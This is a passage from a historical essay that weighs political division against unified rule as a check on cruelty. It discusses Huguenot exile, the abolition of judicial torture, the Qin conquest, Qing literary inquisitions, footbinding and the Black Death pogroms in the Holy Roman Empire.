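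A writer who fled abroad also needed readers. Educated Europeans shared Latin, and later French, and wrote to each other across borders in what they called the Republic of Letters. A book printed in Amsterdam could get back to Paris or Naples, and its author's reputation did not depend on one king. Mokyr contrasts this with India, which had many states but no comparable community of scholars. In his account, Europe needed both many rulers, so that a banned author had somewhere to go, and a common culture, so that he kept his audience when he left.

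Some writers stayed at home but published their books abroad. The Inquisition kept Galileo under house arrest from 1633 until his death nine years later. But Littlefair, summarising an essay by Mokyr, writes that people smuggled Galileo's banned books out of Italy for publication in the Protestant north. A printer in Leiden published his last major work in 1638. Montesquieu also had *The Spirit of the Laws* printed abroad, anonymously, in Geneva.

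Fleeing to another state could fail when neighbouring rulers hated the same people. The Spanish physician Michael Servetus, who denied the Trinity, escaped from a Catholic prison in France in 1553 and went to Protestant Geneva, where the authorities burned him alive a few months later. Mokyr thinks the outcome was precarious. In Bray, he says "fairly minor rewrites of history" could have left Europe under a Catholic regime hostile to new ideas. This doesn't quite contradict Scheidel's argument that political division was robust, because Europe could have stayed divided among rulers who all persecuted the same minority.

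### The Huguenots

The Huguenots, France's Protestants, fled abroad in much larger numbers. In 1685 Louis XIV revoked the edict that had granted them toleration since 1598. He expelled their ministers but forbade everyone else to leave, and courts sent men caught at the border to row in the galleys. Perhaps 150,000 to 200,000 of the roughly 750,000 Huguenots got out anyway. Most went to the Dutch Republic, England, Switzerland and the German states. Within weeks the ruler of Brandenburg-Prussia, who wanted skilled settlers, offered them land, tax relief and their own churches, and about 20,000 came.

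Louis lost soldiers, weavers and merchants to his enemies. Rivalry between states should penalize a persecutor in this way, but the losses did not change his policy. His successors kept the laws against Protestants, though they enforced them less and less, and France did not give Protestants legal status again until 1787. About three-quarters of the Huguenots had stayed behind, often because they could not afford to leave or would not abandon their families. The relatives of those who did leave could suffer for it. When the philosopher Pierre Bayle attacked French persecution from Rotterdam, officials in France arrested his brother Jacob, who died in prison.

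Escape to other states therefore saved many lives and books, but it worked best for people with portable skills and somewhere to go. It did far less for serfs, prisoners and victims of witch trials or pogroms.

*Two Paths to Prosperity* (2025), by Avner Greif, Mokyr and Guido Tabellini, gives another reason why Europeans could cooperate with strangers. In Conversable Economist's *Interview with Joel Mokyr* (2026), Mokyr explains that extended families weakened in medieval Europe, partly because of the Catholic Church, while clans grew stronger in China. A small family could not provide everything it needed, so Europeans formed guilds, universities, monasteries and self-governing towns with unrelated people. These bodies probably also made it easier to leave a country, since a scholar or believer could join a university or congregation abroad without having relatives there.

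This moves some of the explanation from rivalry between states to variety within them. Turchin is unconvinced that dividing power within states mattered much, and he credits competition between states. The disagreement matters for a singleton, which could allow self-governing universities and cities but could not have a rival.

### A test: the end of judicial torture

Under judicial torture, courts used pain to obtain a confession or the names of accomplices. Most continental states practised it for about five hundred years and then gave it up one by one, so it is a useful test of whether people's ability to leave a state and the example of other states reduced cruelty.

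Torture spread across Europe despite its political division. In 1215 a church council forbade priests to take part in trials by ordeal, in which God was supposed to reveal the guilty. Courts on the continent turned to rules derived from Roman law, under which a judge needed two eyewitnesses or a confession to convict someone of a serious crime. Few murders have two eyewitnesses, so judges tortured suspects to make them confess. Italian cities did this in the thirteenth century, the pope allowed it against suspected heretics in 1252, and lawyers trained in the same universities took the rules to France, Spain and Germany. Europe's common culture, which later protected dissenters, made torture respectable in dozens of rival states. England was a partial exception because a jury could convict without a confession, but the royal council still ordered torture in about eighty recorded cases between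 1540 and 1640.

| State | Abolition | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Scotland | 1708 | The British Parliament acted soon after the union with England |
| Sweden | 1734, 1772 | A new law code left exceptions, which Gustav III ended |
| Prussia | 1740, 1754 | Frederick II acted days after taking the throne, then removed his exceptions |
| Saxony | 1770 | The elector's reform |
| Austria and Bohemia | 1776 | Maria Theresa's decree |
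| Poland | 1776 | A vote of parliament |
| France | 1780, 1788 | Louis XVI first ended torture for confessions, then torture to name accomplices |
| Tuscany | 1786 | A new criminal code, which also abolished the death penalty |
| Dutch Republic | 1798 | A new constitution under French influence |
| Russia | 1801 | Alexander I's decree, after secret limits under Catherine II |
| Bavaria, Hanover, Gotha | 1806, 1822, 1828 | Separate decisions by each state |

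The ability to move between states played a part in Prussia's abolition of torture. In 1690 Saxony banned the jurist Christian Thomasius from teaching and publishing. He moved a few miles across the border to Halle, in Brandenburg, and helped to found a university there. In 1705 he presided over a dissertation that called on Christian states to banish torture from their courts. Frederick admired Thomasius, though his dislike of torture may have had other sources. Saxony abolished torture thirty years after Prussia did.

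Reformers also used foreign examples. Montesquieu pointed out that England did without torture and suffered no harm. The most influential critic, Cesare Beccaria, lived in Milan under Habsburg rule and published *On Crimes and Punishments* anonymously in Livorno, in Tuscany, in 1764. He argued that torture tests a suspect's muscles and nerves, so it frees strong criminals and condemns weak innocents. He also cited England, Sweden and an unnamed wise monarch who was plainly Frederick. The pope banned the book, but French readers had a translation within two years. Voltaire wrote a commentary on it from his estate in France, near enough to Geneva that he could leave the country quickly if he had to. He had already taken up the case of Jean Calas, a Huguenot whom a court in Toulouse had tortured and executed in 1762 for a murder he almost certainly did not commit.

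Division brings the first reform sooner, but it helps the average person only if other rulers copy that reform. In an invented example, any ruler has a 5 percent chance of abolishing torture in a given decade. With twenty independent rulers, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. But if the twenty states are the same size and ignore each other, the average share of people who gain protection is still 5 percent, the same as under one ruler.

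They did copy it, and the order in which they did suggests that ideas mattered more than competitive pressure. In Turchin's account, rivalry favours whatever helps a state survive, such as better cannon or more willing taxpayers. Torturing a few suspects each year hardly affected a state's chances in war. France was one of the strongest powers in Europe and kept torture until the 1780s. Frederick did not publish his order of 1740, so he can't have meant it to attract settlers. Most abolitions came in the decades after Beccaria's book, in strong and weak states alike.

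Central authority also sped up the abolition of torture inside each ruler's lands. Maria Theresa ended torture in Austria and Bohemia with one decree, but in Milan and the Austrian Netherlands, where local courts had more independence, judges resisted and torture remained lawful into the 1780s. The small German states were among the last to abolish it. Union with England ended legal torture in Scotland, and the Dutch abolished it after a French invasion. Unity helped once the people at the top favoured reform, but in China a single government kept judicial torture lawful until 1905.

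The legal historian John Langbein gives less credit to the philosophers. In his view, torture was already losing its purpose in the seventeenth century, because judges had begun to sentence people to the galleys or the workhouse on evidence too weak for a death sentence. They no longer needed a confession to punish a suspect. His account explains why courts used torture less before Beccaria wrote, but not why so many governments formally banned it within a few decades. Even after abolition, Prussian judges, for example, could still have a suspect beaten for lying.

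The most likely account combines these explanations. Judges came to need torture less, division produced early examples and safe places to print, and the argument spread through a shared culture to rulers who could act on it. Mokyr thinks the Enlightenment also depended on political division. If he is right, the causes are hard to separate, because the ideas that ended torture were partly a product of division. Still, Europeans had used torture for centuries while the continent was divided, before those ideas appeared.

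### How much did division matter?

The contrast between divided Europe and united China is less sharp than it first appears. Turchin notes that Charlemagne, Napoleon and Hitler each united large parts of Europe, and that China was once mostly divided for more than three centuries. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues report that China was under one government for 1,142 of the 2,132 years between 221 BCE and 1911, or 54 percent. Scheidel can reply that the European empires were brief. Charlemagne's grandsons divided his in 843, and Napoleon's lasted about a decade. Turchin agrees that the difference is real, since after Rome the periods of unity became shorter in Europe and longer in China.

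Koyama's objection is harder to answer. He finds the emphasis on division fairly persuasive, but says nobody knows "how much it mattered". Division may have been essential to some of the many developments that accompanied it and a minor influence on others. Most of the evidence also comes from comparing two regions. The same doubt applies to division's effect on cruelty, which nobody has tried to measure as carefully.

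The clearest harm from division was war. In 1695 France had 400,000 soldiers in a population of 20 million, or 2 percent, more than three times the share in the Roman Empire around 100 CE. Koyama and two co-authors found that wars were more common in Europe than in China, though the most destructive premodern wars happened in China. "Humanity paid a staggering price for modernity", Scheidel writes in a passage that Heller reprints. He defends division on the grounds that the eventual growth freed billions of people from hunger and early death. But ordinary Europeans saw little of that growth before the nineteenth century.

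Violence inside European states fell without a universal empire. The criminologist Manuel Eisner used court and coroners' records to estimate that England had about 23 murders per 100,000 people a year in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, and fewer than 2 by the late eighteenth. Old records miss some killings, and better medicine saves some victims, but the fall is too large for either to explain most of it. Rates fell in other parts of western Europe too. If stronger governments were a main cause, as many historians think, then a kingdom of a few million people was large enough to reduce violence within its borders. Such kingdoms could not, however, stop their kings from fighting each other.

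## Unified China: rarer wars, deadlier collapses and enforced orthodoxy

One authority ruled the whole of China proper, the farmland between the Mongolian steppe and the South China Sea, for 1,008 of the 1,800 years up to 1800 CE, according to *Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018). Fewer than 80 states held all or part of it over those 1,800 years, while Europe had 114 independent states in the year 1300 alone. Counts of the years of unity vary because historians disagree about how much territory a dynasty had to hold. For the longer period from 221 BCE to 1911, Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues put the share at 54 percent, but another count used by Ko, Koyama and Sng puts it at about two-thirds. On any count, China also spent centuries divided, so its history allows some comparison between unity and division within a single culture.

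### How Qin conquered its rivals

China was once as divided as Europe. After 771 BCE the Zhou kings lost control of their vassals, and hundreds of small states fought until seven large kingdoms held most of the land. The Warring States period, when these kingdoms fought each other, ended in 221 BCE. In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, the political scientist Hui compares this period with Europe from 1495 to 1815 and asks why one ruler won in China and nobody did in Europe.

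Her answer centres on Qin, a kingdom in the far west. Qin started only 11 of the 161 wars that involved great powers between 656 and 357 BCE, but 51 of the 95 between 356 and 221. The change followed reforms, begun in 356, under which Qin's rulers gave land to every registered man, taxed nearly everything he grew above subsistence, and conscripted him. Soldiers got land and honours for victories and could face torture or death for desertion. The other kingdoms might have stopped Qin by acting together, but they responded jointly to only eight of its 51 attacks. They were busy taking land from each other, and Qin bribed their ministers to break up alliances and dismiss good generals. Hui thinks European rulers failed to conquer their rivals in the same way partly because they relied on hired soldiers, loans and the sale of offices, which made large conquests too expensive. If she is right,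 rivalry between states doesn't reliably keep them independent, and it can make one of them strong enough to conquer the rest.

By 268 BCE Qin also had an official policy of "attacking not only territory but also people", so that its enemies could not recover, according to *Genocide, Extermination and Mass Killing in Chinese History* (2023). Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, puts the recorded deaths among Qin's enemies in major battles between 356 and 236 BCE at more than 1.5 million. If the seven kingdoms had about 30 million people, which is a guess, that is roughly 40 deaths per 100,000 people a year. In the worst decade, 264 to 255 BCE, the recorded deaths total 650,000, or about 220 per 100,000 a year. Neither rate includes Qin's own losses.

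Nearly a third of the 1.5 million supposedly died in one campaign, at Changping in 260 BCE. *A Study on the Battle of Changping* (Wu) describes how Qin's army surrounded the army of Zhao, a kingdom to its north-east, for 46 days. About 400,000 men then surrendered, and the Qin general killed all but the 240 youngest. The story comes from the *Shiji*, a history that Sima Qian wrote about a century and a half later, under the dynasty that replaced Qin. *Biases and Their Sources* (Pines, 2005) points out that no other narrative history of the period survives, and that excavated graves and documents contradict Sima Qian's picture of Qin as half-barbarian.

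Several historians reject the figure for Changping. Derk Bodde found it odd that Zhao lost 50,000 men in months of fighting and then 400,000 at the end. Mark Edward Lewis calls the number "certainly exaggerated", and thinks recorded battle deaths are generally too high because armies used them to decide rewards. Wu replies that the Chinese word for soldiers at the time also covered porters, cooks and labourers, and that many of the dead may have been refugees from the surrounding district. This would make the number easier to believe and the massacre worse. Villagers nearby still find human bones, according to the Chinese news site Sixth Tone, but nobody has found a grave for anything like 400,000 people.

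The conquest did not bring immediate peace. The king of Qin, now the First Emperor, sent armies beyond his new frontiers and conscripted huge numbers of labourers. According to the anthropologist Jordan, hundreds of thousands of people died, were ruined or had to move because of the emperor's wars, building projects and whims. Rebellions broke out soon after his death, and his dynasty fell in 206 BCE, fifteen years after it united China.

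The Han dynasty that followed ruled a mostly peaceful interior for about two centuries. If its rule prevented 40 violent deaths per 100,000 a year in a population averaging 40 million, it would have taken about 94 years to save 1.5 million lives. But the Han also massacred the Xiongnu, nomads to the north, between 133 and 91 BCE, and wiped out the Qiang, a people on the western frontier, in 169 CE. Division did not protect minorities either. In 350, when several rulers were fighting over northern China, one of them ordered the extermination of the Jie people.

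### One dangerous frontier

China reunited after most of its collapses, and Ko and colleagues, like Turchin, think the steppe helps explain why. Mounted nomads could raid Chinese farmland and retreat across the grass, where they had no cities for a Chinese army to capture. Before 1800, every major invasion of China came from the north. Western Europe was farther from the steppe but had enemies on more sides, including Vikings to the north, Arabs to the south and Magyars to the east.

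Their model reduces a continent to a straight line with people spread evenly along it. Invaders strike one end or both, and the damage fades with distance. Each ruler chooses where to put the capital and how large an army to raise. An army twice as large costs four times as much, and any army gets weaker the farther it goes from the capital. If too few people are safe from the invaders, a revolution follows.

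Suppose two states share the continent and invaders come from one side only. The exposed state must fund its defence from half the continent's revenue while also arming against its neighbour. A single empire could mount the same defence with twice the revenue, so it can survive threats that would bankrupt the smaller state. If invaders come from both sides, however, the empire has to defend two distant frontiers from one capital. Two states can then defend them more cheaply, provided that armies lose strength quickly over distance, as they did before railways. With no invaders, the empire needs no army, but two states still arm against each other.

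The model fits the location of China's capitals. Changan (now Xi'an) and Beijing were both close to the northern frontier and far from the largest populations, yet one or the other was the capital for 84 percent of the years of unified rule.

Ko and colleagues tested the idea on 203 decades between 220 BCE and 1839. An extra nomadic attack lowered the probability that one regime ruled China by 1.2 percentage points in the same decade, but raised it by about 2 points in the next. Because a united China tended to stay united, this small net gain grew over time to 6.3 points. The estimate was 8.3 points using a different method that allowed for the possibility that nomads attacked when China was weak. China averaged 2.5 attacks a decade, so the total effect could be large.

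These long-run estimates are less reliable than they look. The figure of 6.3 is the net gain of 0.76 of a point divided by 0.121, a measure of how quickly the effect of a shock fades, and a modest error in either number would change the result a lot. Using droughts and floods to pick out attacks with causes outside Chinese politics raised the estimate to 20.4 points. The paper advises caution about that figure, since bad weather can also bring down a dynasty by ruining harvests. It also says the steppe cannot explain why periods of division became so much shorter after 1300.

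The model also implies lower taxes under an empire. An emperor who can't protect everyone may find it cheaper to cut taxes than to raise more troops, since people with more money have less reason to rebel. In 1750 the Chinese government collected about 12 grams of silver per person, while European governments collected an average of 58. That was 6 percent of the cost of bare subsistence in China and 27 percent in Europe. Chinese officials also charged unofficial fees not included in these figures, so the real gap was smaller, but ordinary Chinese were probably paying much less for armies.

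### Why collapses killed so many

Settled states fought each other less often in China than in Europe, but Ko and colleagues count five wars before 1750 that killed more than five million people in China, compared with two in Europe. They took the death tolls from a compendium by Matthew White and call all such figures "highly speculative", useful only for showing rough scale. Most of the victims died of hunger or disease.

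China's population rose faster than Europe's in good times and fell further in bad ones. By one estimate, it dropped by about 30 million, or nearly a third, between 1223 and 1292, during and after the Mongol conquest. It may have dropped again, by up to a quarter, when the Mongol dynasty fell. After the fall of Rome, Europe as a whole had only one comparable drop, during the Black Death. But the Mongol conquest is weak evidence against unity, because China was already divided among several states when the Mongols attacked.

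The An Lushan rebellion is a better test. By 755 the Tang dynasty had put most of its best troops on the frontiers, and An Lushan, a general of steppe descent, commanded three of its armies in the north-east. When he turned against the court, the interior had few soldiers to stop him, and he held both capitals within eight months. The government called back its western garrisons, which let Tibetan armies move in. Neither side would accept half the empire, since each claimed the right to rule all of it, and the war lasted until 763. Armies took farmers' grain, and fighting cut the canal that carried food from the south.

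When one state in a divided region fails, its neighbours still have their armies and food supplies. In the model, rival states also raise larger armies than they need against invaders, so together they protect at least as much territory as an empire would. China's rulers saved money in peacetime by doing without this protection.

Nobody knows how many people the rebellion killed. The tax register fell from about 53 million people in 755 to about 17 million in 764, partly because whole provinces had stopped sending in full returns. Some writers have nonetheless treated the entire drop of 36 million as deaths. White estimates 13 million. Even that would mean about 2,500 deaths per 100,000 people a year over the decade, or 250 a year averaged over the century. The real toll could be much lower. After the Han dynasty fell, the register shrank from over 50 million people to 7 million, but the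 historian Cao Shuji thinks about 23 million were alive in the late third century.

The fall of the Ming dynasty followed a similar course, but foreign invaders played a larger part. Drought, epidemics and unpaid soldiers led to rebellions in the 1630s. Rebels took Beijing in 1644. The Manchus, a people from the north-east, then invaded and spent decades conquering the country under their own Qing dynasty. A common estimate is that 25 million people died, but this includes victims of famines and epidemics that began before the invasion. A man who survived the Manchu sack of Yangzhou in 1645 wrote that 800,000 people had died there, which is probably more than the city's population.

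Rebellion could kill as many people without an invasion. The Taiping war of 1850 to 1864 was fought between the Qing and a Christian-inspired rebel kingdom. Naked Capitalism's *Stationary Bandits, State Capacity, and the Malthusian Transition* (2018) repeats Cao's estimate that it caused 70 million casualties. Older estimates are usually between 20 and 30 million.

Everyday violence seems to have been low between these disasters. Zhiwu Chen, Kaixiang Peng and Lijun Zhu estimate from case reports sent to Beijing that Qing China had fewer than 2 homicides per 100,000 people a year, about the level England reached in the late eighteenth century. Local officials had reasons to hide killings, so the true rate was probably higher. Still, a Chinese villager could easily live a whole life without seeing a war, though a later war could kill all his grandchildren. The figures are too poor to show whether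 this pattern killed a larger share of people over two thousand years than Europe's frequent smaller wars.

### Did unity lock in Confucian ideas?

MacAskill takes one of his main examples of lasting values from the Warring States period. Kings who needed advice supported many kinds of thinkers, whom later writers called the Hundred Schools of Thought. A Happier World, a video series based on his book, describes three of them. Confucians taught self-improvement, duty within the family and obedience to rulers. Legalists thought people were selfish and needed heavy punishments and a strong state. Mohists believed in caring about other people as much as oneself and doing whatever benefited the most people. Qin adopted Legalism and suppressed the other schools. After Qin fell, the Han turned to Confucianism, which every later dynasty supposedly embraced until 1912.

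In a passage quoted by the philosopher Schliesser (2022) in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, MacAskill compares Chinese culture to glass. He says the culture could take many shapes while the schools competed, but by the Song dynasty (960 to 1279) it had "cooled and set", after which change was still possible but much harder.

Legalism provides the first evidence that total control is not enough to make a society's values last. The First Emperor had no rival state to fear, and in 213 BCE he ordered the burning of other schools' books, yet his official doctrine lasted no longer than his dynasty. A later government could change the official values and keep the institutions that people with different values had built. The Han inherited many of Qin's practices and institutions, as Pines notes, including its system of appointed officials and much of its penal law. In the first century BCE,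 Emperor Xuan reportedly scolded his heir for wanting to rely on Confucians alone.

The history of Buddhism is also hard to reconcile with the idea that unification brought enforced orthodoxy. Buddhism came from India in about the first century CE and spread most widely between the third and sixth centuries, when China was usually divided. The emperors who reunited the country then supported it with money and land. In 845 Emperor Wuzong closed more than 4,000 monasteries and forced about 260,000 monks and nuns back into ordinary life, but he died the next year and his successor reversed the policy. Chinese Buddhism never regained all its wealth, though it had won over much of the population under an officially Confucian state.

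Debate also continued under the Song. In the 1070s the chief minister Wang Anshi and his opponents fought over government loans to farmers and the content of the civil service examinations, and both sides cited Confucian classics. In the 1190s the government banned the teachings of the philosopher Zhu Xi as false learning. Orthodoxy became fixed after the Song, and mainly in the examination syllabus. A Mongol emperor made Zhu's commentaries the basis of the examinations in 1313, and they remained so until 1905.

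The syllabus mattered because the state was by far the most attractive employer. Ambitious families all over China had their sons memorise the same books for years, so the emperor had little need to ban others. *The Political Economy of China's Imperial Examination System* (Wang and Yang, 2025) argues that the examinations made the state more stable, and that they developed gradually and had effects nobody at first expected. The examinations also weakened the great aristocratic families who might have led breakaway states, which may be one reason later periods of division were so short.

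Schliesser accepts that the Hundred Schools were unusually creative but thinks MacAskill misses the political reason. The schools flourished during the Warring States period, and Schliesser argues that the absence of an empire helps different values to survive. He complains that MacAskill treats technology as what fixes values in place and pays little attention to institutions, even though most of MacAskill's own historical examples came from conquest. The spread of Buddhism during China's long division supports Schliesser's argument, as does the disappearance of the Mohists as an organised school soon after unification. But the schools' freedom to argue came with wars that left 1.5 million recorded dead. Schliesser doesn't think permanent war is necessary for variety, and suggests that free speech or a complex division of labour might also produce it.

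Confucian rule ended quickly once it lost the support of powerful people. After foreign armies repeatedly defeated China, reformers abolished the examinations in 1905, and the last emperor abdicated in 1912. Official Confucianism was probably never locked in, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define the term, because its long-run fate still depended on events outside China.

### The literary inquisitions

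The Qing emperors sometimes enforced orthodoxy more directly. As Manchus ruling a far larger Chinese population, they worried about insults to their dynasty, and their officials investigated writers whose work could be read as disloyal. One man got into trouble for a poem that asked why the clear wind turned the pages of his book when it could not read. The character for "clear" is also the name of the Qing dynasty, so the line could mean that the Manchus were illiterate. Another writer praised the "bright moon", which might have referred to the previous dynasty, the Ming, whose name means "bright". The emperor spared him at the last moment, saying that poets used such phrases all the time.

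Xue and Koyama (2019), in *Autocratic Rule and Social Capital*, used this unpredictability to study the effects of repression. They matched 86 cases from 1661 to 1788 with decade-by-decade records of local charities in each prefecture, a district of several counties, from 1700 to 1830. These charities supported widows and orphans, ran soup kitchens and paid for burials. They were private and non-political, so the government had no reason to attack them. Xue and Koyama compared the change in each prefecture's charities after its first case with the change over the same years in prefectures that had not yet had one. This removes the effect of permanent differences between prefectures, such as one being richer than another.

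After a place's first case, its number of charities fell by an average of 38 percent relative to unaffected places. An earlier draft of *Autocratic Rule and Social Capital* (Xue and Koyama, 2018) explains that the records don't show when charities closed, so the decline comes entirely from people founding fewer new ones. The gap widened for about four decades and had not closed by the early twentieth century. The likely reason is fear. Anyone could report a careless remark, so educated people avoided public life and each other. *The Literary Inquisition*, a related study by Koyama and Xue, finds that fewer men sat the examinations too.

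Xue and Koyama also found effects long after the Qing fell. In modern surveys, people in affected prefectures are less interested in politics and trust strangers less, though they trust their families as much as people elsewhere do. People born there in the early twentieth century were 5 percentage points less likely to be able to read, in a generation where only about 15 percent could. The gap was much smaller for people who went to school after the government centralised education in the 1930s. It reappeared during the Cultural Revolution of the 1960s and 1970s, when village schools again depended on local cooperation. This pattern is good evidence that the damage was to cooperation rather than to wealth or ability.

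The evidence on charities is stronger than the evidence on modern trust. The timing of a first case depended partly on an emperor's mood, which makes the comparison of charities fairly convincing, although places with many writers might have been changing in other ways. For the modern results, Xue and Koyama had to use a prefecture's distances from the old Manchu capital and the nearest Manchu garrison in place of random variation. They see no obvious way for distance from the capital to affect trust except through the inquisitions. But distance from Manchuria also separates north from south China, and their differences in farming, trade and family organisation could also affect trust.

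Chinese writers had fewer foreign refuges for their books than European writers did, but some banned works survived in Japan. One was a survivor's account of the Yangzhou massacre, which opponents of the Qing reprinted more than two centuries after the killings.

### Footbinding

Families rather than the state inflicted some of the worst suffering in imperial China. A girl's mother or another woman usually began binding her feet when she was between four and eight, folding the smaller toes under the sole and tightening the bandages for years until the arch bent. This caused severe pain and often infection, and left women partly disabled for life. The custom probably began among dancers and rich women in the tenth century, when China was divided, and spread under every later dynasty. By the nineteenth century perhaps half of all Chinese women had bound feet. In a population of 400 million,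 that would mean about 100 million women alive at one time, more than the highest estimate of casualties in the Taiping war.

The Qing emperors disliked footbinding, and Manchu women did not practise it. In the 1660s the government forbade families to bind the feet of girls born from 1662 onwards and threatened their fathers with punishment. Families ignored the ban, and the government withdrew it in 1668. Yet in 1645 the dynasty had ordered Chinese men, on pain of death, to shave the front of their heads and braid the rest. Its soldiers killed large numbers of people who refused, and Chinese men wore the braid for more than 250 years. The emperors could therefore change a bodily custom across the whole country, but they weren't willing to use the same force to protect girls. A man who refused the braid was challenging the dynasty, and any official could check his hair in the street, whereas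 footbinding was hidden indoors and didn't threaten the emperors' rule.

Footbinding ended within about a generation in many places. Christian missionaries and Chinese reformers campaigned against it from the 1870s, with reformers such as Kang Youwei arguing that foreigners were laughing at China. The political scientist Gerry Mackie largely credits societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. A family that stopped alone risked leaving its daughter unmarried, but members of these societies could marry their children to each other. In Dingxian, a rural county south of Beijing, the share of girls with bound feet fell from 99 percent in 1889 to almost none in 1919.

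Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates, who studied elderly village women, think instead that binding kept young girls sitting still to spin and weave, and that it disappeared when cheap factory cloth made their work worthless. Mackie's account better explains how fast the change came, while theirs may explain why some villages changed decades after others. Both causes could easily have worked together.

Government action was only partly responsible for ending footbinding. In a 1902 edict, the dowager empress Cixi mostly asked people to stop. The new republic banned the custom in 1912, and some provincial governments later sent inspectors and imposed fines. By then rival warlords controlled much of the country, so in many places footbinding ended, as it had begun, while China was divided. Imperial rule failed to stop footbinding but did not sustain it, and foreign influence contributed to its end on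 either explanation, whether through trade or embarrassment.

### Death by slicing

Death by slicing, or *lingchi*, was different because only the state could order it. The executioner cut pieces from the prisoner's body before or after killing him, and often stabbed him in the heart early on. Families sometimes paid for this mercy. The penalty entered Chinese law in about the tenth century, again during a time of division, and later dynasties kept it for treason and a few other crimes, including killing a parent and, for a wife, killing her husband. A father who killed his son faced a far lighter sentence, so who suffered the worst punishment depended partly on official ideas about family duty.

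Some Chinese officials thought the penalty was barbaric. In the twelfth century the poet Lu You protested that the victim's heart still beat and his eyes still saw after his flesh was gone. He asked the emperor to abolish the penalty, but it remained legal for another seven hundred years. Here imperial rule did preserve a cruelty, because one law code kept it in force everywhere. But China's smaller neighbours Korea and Vietnam also adopted the penalty, along with other parts of Chinese law, much as rival states in continental Europe had borrowed judicial torture from Roman law.

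The Qing government abolished slicing throughout China in April 1905 on the advice of two legal reformers, Shen Jiaben and Wu Tingfang. Korea had already done so in 1894. Shen believed the punishment was inhumane, but he also had a diplomatic reason for ending it. Western countries and Japan insisted on trying their own citizens in China under their own laws, partly because they considered Chinese punishments savage. Britain had promised in 1902 to give up this privilege once China reformed its courts, though it kept the privilege until 1943. A single decree could end slicing for about 400 million people, but it took foreign pressure to persuade the government to issue it.

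## The Holy Roman Empire: witch trials and pogroms under divided authority

The Holy Roman Empire is harder to classify than China, which had one government for long periods, or Europe as a whole, which had many. It covered most of central Europe, including Germany, Austria and Bohemia, and lasted until 1806. Seven electors chose the emperor: the archbishops of Mainz, Trier and Cologne, the king of Bohemia and three German princes. The empire contained hundreds of territories. Some were ruled by hereditary princes or by bishops, and others were free cities that recognised no lord except the emperor. The emperor ruled his own family's lands directly. Elsewhere he had legal rights that he often could not enforce, so two or three authorities might claim to tax or judge the same person.

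The empire is a good test of whether division protects people because its territories were alike in many other ways, unlike Europe and China, which differed in religion, farming, family life and much more. Most of the territories shared a language, similar laws and, until the 1520s, a church. They went through the same plague and cold summers, but the type of government could change within a few miles. If rival authorities restrained each other, people should have been safest where the emperor had the most rivals.

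### The Black Death pogroms

When plague approached central Europe in 1348, rumours spread that Jews had caused it by poisoning wells. Over the next two years, mobs and town councils attacked Jewish communities across the empire. Pope Clement VI condemned the violence twice, with little effect. In Strasbourg the city's leaders formally sentenced the Jewish community to death, and chroniclers wrote that thousands of people burned.

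In *Plague, Politics, and Pogroms*, Finley and Koyama (2018) asked why the violence was so much worse in some places than in others. They used *Germania Judaica*, a reference work on Jewish settlements, to score 340 communities on a scale of 1 to 5. A community scored 1 if it escaped persecution, 2 if it was expelled, 3 if there were a few deaths, 4 if there was killing on a large scale, and 5 if the whole community was destroyed. Only 37 of the 340 communities escaped persecution.

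Finley and Koyama then compared 64 communities in free cities or at the seats of bishops and archbishops with 276 communities elsewhere. After they allowed for trade routes, farming, earlier pogroms and the spread of the plague, among other things, the average score was 0.8 points higher in free cities than elsewhere, 1.1 points higher at bishops' seats and 1.2 points higher at archbishops' seats. These are large differences on a scale with a four-point range. The steps on the scale are not equal, so averages could mislead, but the result held when they used only the order of the scores and when they only separated deadly persecutions from the rest.

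In their explanation, the Church's ban on Christians lending at interest made lending a valuable business for Jews, which rulers taxed heavily. Jews legally belonged to the emperor, but bishops and city councils increasingly claimed the right to tax them too.

An earlier version of the study, *Plague, Politics, and Pogroms* (Finley and Koyama, 2016), includes a simple model of why this was dangerous. Suppose Jewish lenders would make 12 units of loans if nobody taxed them, and each unit of tax reduces their lending by one unit. A single ruler collects the most revenue with a tax of 6, which leaves 6 units of lending and brings in 6 × 6 = 36. If two rulers tax the same lenders independently, each sets a tax of 4, so lending falls to 4 units and each ruler collects 16. In general, each of n rulers collects α²/(n + 1)², where α is the amount of lending without tax. The two rulers together collect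 32, almost as much as a single ruler, but each has less than half as much to lose if a mob kills the lenders. If protection cost 20, a single ruler would pay for it, but neither of the two rulers would do so alone.

Emperor Charles IV behaved much as the model predicts. He protected the Jews of Prague, his capital, but sold or gave away his rights over Jews in places he did not control. He granted the archbishop of Trier the right to the property of the city's Jews if they were massacred, and he excused Nuremberg's council by letter, in advance, for any harm to the Jews there. Massacres followed in both cities.

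The two versions of the study give the same main estimates but different odds. In the earlier version, the odds of a worse pogrom were about four times as high in a free city. In the published version, they were 1.6 times as high in a free city, 1.8 times in a bishop's seat and 2 times in an archbishop's. But the published estimates imply a ratio of about four for a free city, so the smaller numbers are probably logarithms mistaken for odds.

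More importantly, the published summary compares contested communities with those under the emperor, but in both versions the comparison group also includes communities under secular princes. The evidence about the emperor's own lands is weaker. Communities in the territories of his family, the Luxembourgs, scored about half a point lower in the published version. In the earlier version's fullest estimate, the gap was half that size and could have been due to chance. Communities in Habsburg lands scored almost a point higher than average, although the Habsburg duke Albert II tried to protect Jews. Finley and Koyama reply that the Habsburgs, the emperor's main rivals, contested his authority there. But the duke taxed the Jews in his lands himself, so he should have been well placed to protect them.

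Free cities and bishops' seats were also closer to trade routes and often bigger, so they may have had more Jews and more chroniclers to record attacks on them. Finley and Koyama accounted for signs of wealth, such as synagogues and cemeteries, and for the length of each entry in their source, and the estimates barely changed. No study can rule out every unmeasured difference between towns, but there is good evidence that contested communities suffered more.

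### Expulsion as a claim to independence

Cities continued to use Jews in their disputes with the emperor long after the plague. In *Contexts of State Violence* (2020), the sociologist Kerice Doten-Snitker found that most cities in the western part of the empire did not expel their Jewish residents before 1520, and that the cities which expelled them were trying to settle challenges to their sovereignty.

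Her later research covers 578 territories and towns between 1385 and 1520. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Researcher studies how violent policies spread among governments* (2024), many of the cities that expelled Jews were free cities, whose leaders feared that Jews would be loyal to the emperor. The emperor's taxes on Jews also took money out of the local economy. Expulsion let a city act as if it were independent, and some cities sent their Jews only just beyond the walls. Smaller places without political independence hardly expelled anyone. Cities close to each other did not usually expel Jews at similar times, so the expulsions did not simply spread from neighbour to neighbour.

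### Witch trials across a border

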